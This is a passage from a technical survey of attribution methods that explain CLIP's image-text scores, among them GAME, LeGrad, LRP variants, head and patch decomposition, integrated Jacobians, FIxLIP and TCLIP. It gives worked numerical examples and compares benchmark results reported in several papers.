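GAME keeps a matrix R with one row and one column per token. The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of token j's starting content has reached token i in a way that raises the score. Before the first layer each token holds only its own content, so R starts as the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

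Ā = average over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂S/∂A)

R ← R + Ā R

A contains the layer's attention weights, S is the image-text score, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. After the last layer, the class token's row gives the heat of each patch. For a map of the caption, the closing marker's row gives the heat of each word fragment.

Suppose there are three tokens: the class token, a dog patch and a grass patch. In earlier layers the grass token has taken in some dog content, so its row in R has 0.5 for the dog and 1 for the grass. The class token has taken in nothing so far. The last layer has two heads:

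| What the class token takes in | From the dog token | From the grass token |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, attention × gradient | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06 |
| Head B, attention × gradient | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Average, with negative values set to 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The grass gets a heat of 0.03. The dog gets 0.12 directly and another 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 through the grass token, for a total of 0.135. Without clipping, the two heads' effects on the grass would cancel and its heat would be zero.

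The method goes by several names. Li and colleagues call it Bi-modal, *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) calls it CheferCAM, and *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2025) calls it GAE. It also appears as HilaCAM. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models for surgery, describes a very similar procedure as gradient-based attention rollout.

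*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) used these maps to compare CLIP with a version trained to count. For captions that included an object count, the original CLIP's maps mostly highlighted one of the objects. The retrained model's maps highlighted all of them and gave more relevance to the number word.

### How a few tokens can spoil the map

GAME multiplies each gradient by an attention weight, so a patch that gets little attention stays dark even if it matches the text well. A lawn patch with an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.05 gets 0.03, while a dog patch with a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 1 gets only 0.01. CLIP's last-layer attention is very sparse, so this is probably common.

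Bousselham and colleagues found that the attention often peaks at a few points in the background, and that GAME's maps show similar spots. In one photograph, the map for "Basket" is noisy and barely highlights the basket. Li and colleagues also list GAME among the methods that give inverted and noisy maps on CLIP.

In principle, GAME could correct this. If a background token has stored information about the dog, R should move that token's heat to the dog's tokens. But in R, every token keeps a value of 1 for its own starting content, while the values for content from other tokens, which are products of attention weights and gradients, are usually small. Chefer and colleagues noticed this imbalance and rescaled the rows of R in their rules for attention between image and text. The rule that applies to CLIP does not rescale them, so most of the heat probably stays on the background token.

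### LeGrad

LeGrad avoids the spots by using the gradients without the attention weights. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Average all the tokens that the layer outputs and compare the result with the text, which gives a score for that layer.
2. Compute the gradient of this score with respect to every attention weight in the layer and set negative values to zero.
3. For each patch, average the gradients over all heads and all receiving tokens.

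It then averages the layers' maps and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. In the lawn and dog example, the lawn would get 0.05 and the dog 1. Bousselham and colleagues argue that activations that are the same for every text produce very small gradients and so disappear from the map.

LeGrad explains scores computed from an average of tokens at every layer, rather than CLIP's own score, which comes from the final class token. Its gradients also show where more attention would raise a score, not where the attention went. Cui and Fan raised the same objection to Grad-ECLIP.

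LeGrad scored 48.4% on OpenImages V7 with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 when everything above half the maximum counted as the object. The next best method in the comparison scored 9.4%, and GAME scored 5.9%. The gap is probably due more to the cut-off than to how the methods rank patches, because if a map has one extreme spot, rescaling pushes nearly all of the object below 0.5. CLIP Surgery and GEM did about as well in a similar test in *Grounding Everything*, so LeGrad's result is good but not unusual.

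In a test that removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, LeGrad did best on ViT-B/16 when it used only a few layers, but on ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 it improved as it used more. Bousselham and colleagues infer that larger models gather information into the class token over more layers.

LeGrad also works with other encoders. SigLIP, a later image-text model, makes its image vector with an attention-pooling layer, so LeGrad uses the gradients of that layer's attention instead. It scored 25.4% on OpenImages V7, compared with 7.0% for Grad-CAM. With ImageBind, which can also compare images with sounds, LeGrad raised the mIoU for finding the source of a sound from 18.1% to 38.9%.

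### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards from the output. Each layer divides the relevance of its outputs among its inputs, ideally keeping the total the same. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), GAME's predecessor, combined LRP with gradients. GAME is simpler because it uses the attention weights themselves instead of their LRP relevance.

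The older paper also describes two plain versions of LRP as baselines. Full LRP propagates relevance all the way to the input image, while partial LRP stops at the last attention map. When Bousselham and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet segmentation with OpenCLIP, full LRP had a lower mIoU (33.6%) than partial LRP (40.7%), and both were below LeGrad (58.7%).

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that earlier LRP treats attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP, a newer variant, splits the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. If their product has a relevance of 0.8, each gets 0.4, and the weight's share continues back to the query and key. The result can therefore reflect why a token attended to a patch, as well as what information it received from the patch.

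At the softmax, AttnLRP multiplies each input by its gradient, so it doesn't exactly preserve the total relevance. It outperformed older LRP and GAME in the evaluation that the 2025 paper cites. CLIP's transformers have the same kinds of layers, so the rules should apply to them too, but the LRP scores for OpenCLIP above come from older rules and don't show how well AttnLRP would do.

### Negative relevance for words that don't fit

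GAME sets negative values to zero, which discards evidence against a match. Nam and colleagues keep these values in CLIP4DM (CLIP for dense misalignment), a method for finding words in a caption that don't fit the image. In their opening example, the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope" gets a single score, while CLIP4DM identifies "snowboard" as the wrong word.

CLIP4DM multiplies the text encoder's attention weights by their gradients, without clipping, and averages the results over heads and the last three layers. It does not multiply the layers' matrices together as GAME does, because the product of two negative values would be positive. The closing marker's row contains a value for each word fragment. CLIP4DM averages these values within each word and flags words whose average falls below a threshold, usually −0.00005.

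Nam and colleagues tested the method on nocaps-FOIL, where one object in a caption has been replaced with a similar one. The method had to pick the wrong word:

| Method | Correct word found (%) |
|---|---|
| ALOHa, which uses reference captions and several other models | 45.2 |
| CLIP4DM, ViT-B/32 | 60.3 |
| CLIP4DM, ViT-H/14 | 71.6 |
| ViT-H/14, deleting one word at a time | 56.6 |
| ViT-H/14, gradients without attention weights | 42.3 |

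Dropping the attention weights helps LeGrad on images but makes the method much worse on captions. The weights' usefulness therefore seems to depend on the encoder and the task.

The results also depend on the threshold. On Rich-HF, a set of generated images with prompts that people had checked word by word, lowering the threshold from −0.00001 to −0.00005 raised the share of flagged words that were wrong from 36.5% to 48.7%, but reduced the share of wrong words that the method found from 51.6% to 23.1%. The method did best on nouns and worst on numbers and prepositions, which Nam and colleagues attribute to known weaknesses of CLIP. They also report difficulties with backgrounds and small objects.

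### Splitting the image vector into patches and heads

Decomposition uses the fact that the final class token is a sum of what each layer added to it. Gandelsman and colleagues divide the attention part of this sum into one vector for each patch i, layer l and head h:

c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) · P · W(l, h) · z(i, l)

Here z(i, l) is the token of patch i as it enters the attention step, and W(l, h) combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that merges the heads. The number α(i, l, h) is the class token's attention to the patch, and P is CLIP's projection. If t is the text vector, scaled to length 1, and u the image vector, then the term contributes

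c(i, l, h) · t / |u|

to the score. Together with the contributions of the feed-forward steps and of the class token itself, these terms add up to the score. We can sum them over layers and heads to get a heatmap, or over patches to see what each head contributes:

| Contribution to the score for "dog" | Head A | Head B | Total for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Grass patch | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
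| Total for the head | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The decomposition keeps the attention weights, which MaskCLIP's map leaves out, and the negative effects, which GAME discards. The difference between the maps for two texts shows which patches make the image more similar to one text than to the other.

### The effect of normalization

The final layer normalization seems to prevent a simple sum, because it subtracts the mean μ of the class token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

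LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Gandelsman and colleagues run CLIP on the image and record μ and σ. With these fixed, the normalization only multiplies its input by γ/σ and adds the constant β − γμ/σ. They absorb the factor γ/σ into P and divide the constant equally among the terms.

The sum is then exact for that image, but a term doesn't measure how much the score would change without it, because removing any term also changes σ and the length of the image vector. Suppose the dog contributes (3, 0) to the image vector, the grass contributes (0, 4), and the text vector is (1, 0). The score is 3/5 = 0.6. The grass's term in that sum is 0, but removing the grass would raise the score to 1.

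For small changes, a gradient accounts for the normalization. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches after rewriting the class token as a combination of learned components. They removed components from each ImageNet image, starting with the most important, and measured the average remaining score, so a lower score means a better ranking. Ranking components by their alignment with the text left 20.0%, while multiplying alignment by the component's strength left 17.5%. Integrated gradients, which accounts for the normalization, left 17.7%, and a random order left 25.3%. In this test, therefore, a component's strength mattered much more than the correction for normalization. The terms in the decomposition include strength because they are dot products with vectors of different lengths.

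### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers matter most by using mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over ImageNet. This removes only the part of the contribution that varies from image to image. A component that adds 0.05 to every image's score with "dog" can therefore account for a large part of that score and still look unimportant.

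Replacing all the feed-forward contributions lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points in ViT-L/14 and 1.7 in ViT-H/14. Removing the class token's attention to itself also lowered accuracy by only about one point, so nearly all of the attention terms' contribution to accuracy comes from the patches.

### Heatmaps and a disputed segmentation result

For segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues computed a heatmap for the name of the object in each image and subtracted the average heatmap for all ImageNet classes. As with feature surgery, the resulting map depends on the other classes as well as the named one.

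Bousselham and colleagues ran the method again for their comparison with LeGrad. They call it TextSpan, although TextSpan is really the algorithm that labels the heads and has no part in drawing the map. The scores on ImageNet segmentation, in %, were:

| Measure | Decomposition, original paper | Decomposition, LeGrad paper | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels labelled correctly | 75.2 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
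| Average precision | 81.6 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| Mean IoU | 54.5 | 40.3 | 58.7 |

The two papers give identical scores for the older methods, but they differ by 14 points on the decomposition's mIoU. They almost agree on its average precision, which needs no cut-off. So their maps probably rank the patches in nearly the same order, and most of the disagreement may come from how each paper rescaled the maps and chose the object's boundary.

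The decomposition and LeGrad performed almost equally well in a test of faithfulness. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, CLIP's accuracy averaged 14.3% for the decomposition and 14.0% for LeGrad (lower is better). LeGrad is much faster, processing 96 images per second compared with 3.8 for the decomposition.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

Each head's contribution can be compared with any text, so Gandelsman and colleagues looked for short descriptions of what each head responds to. TextSpan takes a head's output for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions written with ChatGPT:

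1. Compute the dot product of every description with the head's output for every image.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most between images.
3. Remove this description's direction from the head's outputs and from all the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Step 3 prevents TextSpan from choosing the same idea twice. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the descriptions are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.44) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", about 7.5 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so TextSpan chooses "red" first. Removing the first coordinate lowers the variance for "crimson" to about 0.19 and leaves "round" at 1, so TextSpan chooses "round" second.

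In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, some heads had a single clear theme, but many did not. The top descriptions for one head in the last layer were about the number of objects, and heads in the layer before it specialized in colours, shapes or letters. Accuracy was 72.8% with only 60 descriptions for each head in the last four layers and averages for everything else, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

Breaking the score down by both head and patch shows which parts of the image contribute to it through each head. For one geolocation head, the match with "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the patches on the Eiffel Tower.

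### Removing heads that carry a misleading cue

The labels also make it possible to remove information that misleads CLIP. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned places and replaced their direct contributions with averages. The table shows the accuracy, in %, for the combination of bird and background on which the model did worst:

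| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

For ViT-L/14, removing the location heads helps far more than removing random heads, which is good evidence that the location heads carried the misleading cue. The benefit is much smaller in the other two models.

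A person had to read the descriptions and choose the heads. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) instead compares CLIP's right and wrong answers on images where the cue points to the wrong class. The idea is that heads carrying the cue have more influence when CLIP gets such an image wrong, and heads carrying the correct attribute have more influence when CLIP answers correctly.

### Class-token maps and patch-token maps

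In *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) used CLIP heatmaps to darken the parts of an image that don't matter for a question before giving the image to a vision-language model. They computed one map from the decomposed class token and another by comparing the final patch tokens with the text. The second map was inverted, so they subtracted its values from 1, as RCLIP does.

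They compared the maps on a photograph containing a computer, a chair and a blanket. When the question changed, the class-token map moved between the blanket and the computer, but the patch-token map stayed almost the same. For a question about the computer, the patch-token map still gave high values to the chair and the blanket. In this example, the reversed patch map separates objects from the background but doesn't show which object the text names.

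Yu and colleagues attribute the high similarity of blank patches to the storage role that Darcet and colleagues proposed for outlier tokens. They illustrate the difference between the maps but don't measure it over many images. Their class-token map uses the cosine between each patch's contribution and the text, which ignores the contribution's length, so the map can highlight a patch that added almost nothing to the image vector.

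Combining the two maps worked best for their purpose. If the maps have values a and b at a patch, the combined value is a + b − ab, which is high if either map is high. The combined map raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 32.8 to 35.3.

### Other encoders

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers. For CLIP's ResNets, Bu and Gandelsman decompose only the attention pooling, splitting its output by channel as well as by head and location.

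They found that a channel paired with one head nearly always moves the image vector along the same line. When they replaced every pair's contribution with a multiple of one fixed direction plus a constant, RN50x16 kept its ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%. Doing the same for whole channels lowered accuracy to 66.9%, because one channel can have different effects through different heads. For example, one channel responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it.

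To segment an image, Bu and Gandelsman choose the pairs whose directions best match the class name and multiply the resulting heatmap by the heatmap from the ordinary decomposition by location. This improved mIoU by 15% over earlier training-free methods for CLIP's ResNets.

### What a direct contribution leaves out

A direct contribution measures only the last step in the path information takes through the layers. The term for a lawn patch in layer 12 includes everything the class token received from that position, including information about the dog that reached the lawn's token in earlier layers. The map then highlights the lawn even though the information came from the dog. GAME is designed to trace information back to its source, but its small off-diagonal values limit how much saliency it can reassign.

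The same limit applies to the finding that feed-forward steps hardly matter. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons, the hidden units of these steps, and distinguished three kinds of effect:

- The first-order effect is what a neuron adds directly to the final class token.
- The second-order effect is what it adds to any token and later attention layers then carry to the class token.
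- The indirect effect is the total change in the output when we alter the neuron and let the rest of the network run.

The first-order effects are nearly constant, but the second-order effects are large. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of layer 9 in ViT-B/32 with averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Altering the neurons themselves reduced it only to 52.3%, which they attribute to self-repair, where later parts of the network compensate. Removing a component and measuring the change in score can therefore understate its role.

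Second-order effects still capture only part of a neuron's influence. Their calculation holds the later attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect the neuron has on where later layers attend. It also leaves out paths through later feed-forward layers.

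## Linking caption words to image regions

A heatmap for a whole caption shows which patches contributed to CLIP's score, but not which words they matched. Suppose the text is "dog, grass" and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the image vector be the plain sum of its patch vectors and the text vector the plain sum of its word vectors, without scaling to length 1. The dog patch is (1, 0), the grass patch (0, 1), the word "dog" (1, 0) and the word "grass" (0, 0.8). The text vector is then (1, 0.8), so the caption's map gives the dog patch 1 and the grass patch 0.8. Multiplying every patch by every word separates the two matches:

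| | "dog" | "grass" | Caption's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass patch | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total for the word | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose CLIP's vectors linked the words to the wrong patches, with "dog" at (0.2, 0.8) and "grass" at (0.8, 0). The dog patch would match "grass" four times as well as "dog", and the grass patch would match only "dog", but every total in the table would stay the same. The error therefore couldn't be detected from Grad-ECLIP's separate maps for the image and the words, or from CLIP4DM, which gives each word a value but no location.

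Second-order attribution divides the full caption's score among pairs of image patches and words. Drawing a new map for the word "dog" alone would instead explain the score of a different text.

### Integrating the gradients of both encoders

The idea is older than its use on CLIP. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, explained why a network finds two images similar. Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each number m in the two output vectors. This gives a relevance Rₘ(i) for every feature i of the first image and R′ₘ(j) for every feature j of the second. The value of a pair is

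Σₘ Rₘ(i) R′ₘ(j)

In networks that use only ReLUs and have no bias terms, the values of all pairs add up exactly to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues used the method to check a model that compares scanned historical astronomical tables.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extended a related method to models with two different encoders. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), BiLRP and this method both take the form of a product of two matrices that relate outputs to inputs. BiLRP gets these matrices from propagation rules, while Moeller and colleagues get them from gradients.

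Write the score as f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), where g is the image encoder, h the text encoder, a the image and b the caption. The method also needs two reference inputs that should carry no information. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, r_a, and a text made of padding tokens, r_b. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Move in a straight line from the black image to the real image, and average the gradients of each output number g_k along the way. The averages form the integrated Jacobian Jᵃ, which has one row per output number and one column per input feature.
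2. Do the same for the caption to get Jᵇ.
3. Combine them for each image feature i and text feature j:

A(i, j) = (a − r_a)ᵢ × [Σ_k Jᵃ(k, i) Jᵇ(k, j)] × (b − r_b)ⱼ

A patch token and a word token each have hundreds of features. Summing A over the features of both gives one value per patch-word pair, so ViT-B/16 and a ten-token caption produce a table of 196 × 10 values. The column for "dog" is the heatmap for that word. We add up the columns of several words to get a heatmap for a phrase, and add up the rows of the patches inside a box to see which words the box matches.

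What the table adds up to follows from the way gradients work. Adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change, so

Σᵢ (a − r_a)ᵢ Jᵃ(k, i) = g_k(a) − g_k(r_a)

The same holds for the caption. The sum of all pairs is therefore

[g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)] = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

If the three scores that involve a reference are close to zero, the table's entries sum to about CLIP's score. Moeller and colleagues rely on this approximation, but it can be poor. Suppose the real pair scores 0.30, the black image with the real caption 0.18, the real image with the padding text 0.16, and the two references together 0.15. The entries then sum to 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.11, little more than a third of the real pair's score.

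In practice, Moeller and colleagues average over 50 points on each path. They start from the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder because starting from the pixels would take a lot of computation.

### How well the table finds the named objects

To test the tables, Moeller and colleagues selected the words that name an object and checked whether the resulting heat fell inside the object's box. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO. In a second test, they deleted patches from the image in order of their heat while keeping the caption intact, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score (lower is better). For OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

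| Method | Hottest patch in box (%) | Median share of heat in box (%) | Area under deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing final patch and word tokens | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.97 |
| Comparing hidden patch and word tokens | 38.1 | 29.8 | 20.91 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 20.25 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 21.04 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 16.33 |
| Random order | – | – | 20.47 |

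The first row is the patch-text similarity map computed for each word separately. It has the familiar problem that deleting the patches it ranks highest lowers the score more slowly than deleting patches at random, so those patches affect CLIP's score less than an average patch does.

Interaction-CAM simplifies integrated Jacobians by using a single gradient instead of the average and zeros as the references. It performs much worse, which suggests that the averaging is worth the extra computation. InteractionLIME hides random patches and words and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. It finds important words about as well as integrated Jacobians but does poorly on patches. Moeller and colleagues suspect that its 1,000 samples are enough for about ten words but too few for about 200 patches.

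They then used the method to compare ViT-B/16 models trained on different data. They also fine-tuned each model for five epochs on COCO's training images and captions, using the ordinary contrastive loss and no boxes:

| Original training | Hottest patch in box (%), before → after | Median share of heat in box (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 → 82.9 | 72.3 → 78.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 → 83.2 | 49.4 → 71.1 |
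| CommonPool | 58.8 → 67.1 | 43.0 → 57.7 |
| DataComp | 56.0 → 75.1 | 38.5 → 72.4 |
| DFN | 54.3 → 74.6 | 46.5 → 71.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 → 77.1 | 44.2 → 57.5 |

OpenAI's model performs far better than the LAION model before fine-tuning, but the LAION model matches it on the first measure afterward. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models, despite their enormous training sets, need explicit exposure to some kinds of objects before they firmly link the word to the image region.

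Results vary even more between object classes than between models. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, an average of 92% of the heat for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Scores were also low for cell phones and baseball bats. Some of this gap probably comes from box size, because even a uniform map puts more of its heat inside a large box than a small one. But box size can't explain the gains from fine-tuning, which were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks.

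The table can also contain negative values. For images with two different objects, both mentioned in the caption, the value between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the value between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP penalizes mismatches. However, the signs are relative to the references. If the black image matches "dog" fairly well, a patch that matches "dog" less well gets a negative value even if its similarity to the word is positive.

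Changing the caption provides more direct evidence. In 100 hand-checked COCO examples, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. The image-text similarity score fell in 95.2% of the pairs, as did the value linking the word to the original object's box. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of the pairs, but the value fell in only 74.1%.

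About half of the worst failures, those with less than 20% of the heat inside the box, came from scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports grounds. The boxes can't show whether CLIP used those surroundings.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the CLIP patch-word values in these tables as predictions of where people look in a scene while they process a sentence.

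### Patches and words as players in a game

FIxLIP (faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training models) finds pairs of related image patches and text tokens by hiding parts of both inputs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats every patch and token as a player in a cooperative game. The value ν(M) of a set of players M is CLIP's similarity score when only those players are visible. The method hides patches by setting them to zero after CLIP's usual colour normalization, and hides tokens by preventing the text encoder from attending to them. The start and end markers always stay visible.

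To measure how much a patch i and a word j contribute together, we can compare four scores:

Δ(M) = ν(M with i and j) − ν(M with i) − ν(M with j) + ν(M)

Suppose the score is 0.30 with both the dog patch and the word "dog" visible, 0.22 with only the patch, 0.21 with only the word, and 0.18 with neither. Adding both raises the score by 0.12. The patch alone adds 0.04 and the word alone adds 0.03, so the remaining 0.05 is their interaction. This interaction, Δ(M), depends on the set M of other players (patches and words) that are visible. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is the average of Δ(M) over random sets M that include each of the other players with probability p.

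Moeller and colleagues start from a sum of the same form. They compare the whole image and whole caption with their references, whereas FIxLIP compares a single patch and a single word. In the toy example, where the score is a sum of products, both methods reproduce the table of products exactly.

FIxLIP estimates all the interactions at once by fitting a formula to the scores of many masked inputs:

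ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here e₀ is a constant, eᵢ is the separate effect of visible player i, and eᵢⱼ is the interaction between visible players i and j. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. The fit minimises the average squared error over random masks that keep each player visible with probability p. At p = 0.5 all masks count equally, while a higher p gives more weight to masks that hide little and so look more like normal inputs. The fitted values can also be turned back into an ordinary heatmap, where the heat of player i is eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ.

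### Making millions of scores affordable

An image and caption with 226 tokens in total have 2²²⁶ possible masks, so FIxLIP must sample them. This takes much less compute because CLIP encodes images and captions separately. If we encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, we can compare every image with every caption and get a million scores from 2,000 encodings.

These scores aren't independent, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the fitting error is still correct on average, and they bound its noise. By their formula, the million scores in this example are equivalent to between 500 and a million independent ones. In their measurements, the shortcut made the model's computation more than 20 times faster and the complete explanation about five times faster. Their main experiments used about two million scores per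 image-caption pair.

The large number of unknowns is also a problem. With 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, ViT-B/16 has 25,425 pairs to fit. FIxLIP can limit the fit to the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a token, or first select the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual effects, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

### Testing the interactions

Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and used the names of one to four of the objects as the text. A good explanation should link each name positively to its own photograph and negatively to the others. The score is the share of all interaction strength that has the right sign in the right place, and random values get 0.25. For ViT-B/32:

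| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

GAME, Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values (an average of each player's individual contributions) fail with four objects because their design gives them no way to link different words to different regions. The last two rows offer a more informative comparison, with Integrated Jacobians separating several objects better than FIxLIP but doing worse with one.

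The ranking of methods changes when patches and words are removed together. On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP was better than all the other methods at finding combinations whose removal quickly lowered the score. It also found combinations whose removal raised the score. Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians do poorly here because they leave out the separate effects of patches and words and the interactions within the image or the caption. This doesn't contradict the good deletion results that Moeller and colleagues reported, because they changed only one input at a time.

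In another test, the researchers drew new random masks and compared each method's predicted ranking of the scores with the real one. FIxLIP again did best, and the other methods reached rank correlations of about 0.5. FIxLIP has an advantage in this test because it was fitted to masks of the same kind.

In one of their examples, the caption mentions a doll suspended between two parking meters, and the strongest interaction in the table of pairs links "doll" to a patch containing the written word "dollar". A single heatmap for the caption could highlight the same patch without showing which word was responsible.

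### What each method takes for granted

Integrated Jacobians need access to the network's gradients, which they compute at blends of real and reference representations that no photograph or sentence would produce. FIxLIP needs only CLIP's similarity scores, but it computes them for images with missing regions and captions with missing words. Both methods therefore depend on how CLIP responds to unusual inputs.

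The values that integrated Jacobians assign to pairs add up to a known total, apart from small numerical errors. FIxLIP's formula only approximates the similarity scores, including the score for the complete image and caption, but it separates a patch's effect alone from its effect in combination with a particular word.

The choice of reference affects both methods. A dark patch may differ so little from a black reference that it gets a low value even if it shows the named object. FIxLIP hides a patch by replacing it with a filler colour, so a patch already close to that colour changes little. Baniecki and colleagues found that the score of a fully hidden input stays about the same for captions of different lengths, but this doesn't show that another filler would give the same interactions.

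The biggest difference is what "patch" and "word" mean. By the second-last layer, attention has already mixed the tokens, so in "a red cube" the token for "cube" can also carry information about "red". Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that such tokens no longer belong strictly to their positions. A high value between "cube" and a patch might therefore come from the patch's colour, or from content mixed in from elsewhere in the image. FIxLIP avoids this ambiguity by hiding the patch or word before any mixing.

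Most first-order methods take about a second, while a FIxLIP explanation with millions of scores takes much longer. The main difficulty with integrated Jacobians is memory. Baniecki and colleagues couldn't run the method's released code on ViT-B/16 with captions longer than 24 tokens.

### Comparing words with patches directly

*What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026), a paper at a workshop on explainable computer vision, proposes TCLIP (Token CLIP), a method that uses no gradients and needs much less computation. TCLIP projects the final word tokens and patch tokens into CLIP's shared space and computes the cosine similarity of every word-patch pair. To get finer maps, it repeats this for 25 slightly shifted copies of the image, realigns the maps and averages them after dropping extreme values. It then fits two bell curves to the heat values and sets every value below the point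 where the curves cross to the map's minimum.

With ViT-B/32, TCLIP's boxes were correct for 19.07% of COCO objects, compared with 12.82% for GAME and 12.73% for gScoreCAM. In the pointing game on ImageNet-S, TCLIP's hottest point lay on the object in 77.5% of images. That comparison leaves out Grad-ECLIP, for which Zhao and colleagues had reported 88.99% on the same dataset. TCLIP's mean IoU on ImageNet-S was 38.17%, compared with 34.71% for CLIP Surgery.

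These results are hard to reconcile with earlier findings. Moeller and colleagues tested the same comparison of final tokens, and the highest-scoring patch was in the correct box only 21.4% of the time. Kang and colleagues also found that words had low similarity to the patches showing their objects. Neither averaging over shifted images nor thresholding to keep the highest values can correct an inverted map. The texts may explain part of the difference, since Khan and Lee used class names, mostly single words, whereas Moeller and colleagues selected words from full captions.

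This also means the measurements don't test TCLIP's main purpose, which is to separate the words of a longer text. The evidence for that is a set of example images. For "a woman with her dog and cat", the maps isolate the woman and each animal, and the map for "with" covers the area between them. But there is no correct region for "with", so it is hard to say whether that map is right.

TCLIP is even further removed from CLIP's score than the patch-text map is, because the score doesn't use the final word tokens either. The values in TCLIP's table don't add up to the score, although Khan and Lee describe the table as a decomposition of it. They acknowledge that TCLIP treats all words as equally important and plan to weight the words by CLIP's attention.

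*ABE-CLIP* (2025) avoids this objection by changing the score. It uses the same kind of table to match attributes with objects in captions such as "a yellow cylinder and a red cube". For each word, it averages the cosine similarities between the word and its most similar patches, then averages the results over all words. The table directly explains this new score, which is different from CLIP's.

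### Turning ordinary heatmaps into pairs

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure how each caption word changes the heatmap produced by an existing method, Grad-ECLIP. They hide different sets of words, compute a heatmap each time, and calculate each word's average effect on the heat of an image patch.

Suppose the dog patch has a heat of 0 without either word, 0.5 with "dog", 0.1 with "grass" and 0.7 with both. Adding "dog" raises the heat by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, an average of 0.55. The average for "grass" is 0.15. The two averages add up to the full 0.7. The paper proves that such effects always add up to the original heat, once we include any heat that remains when everything else is hidden.

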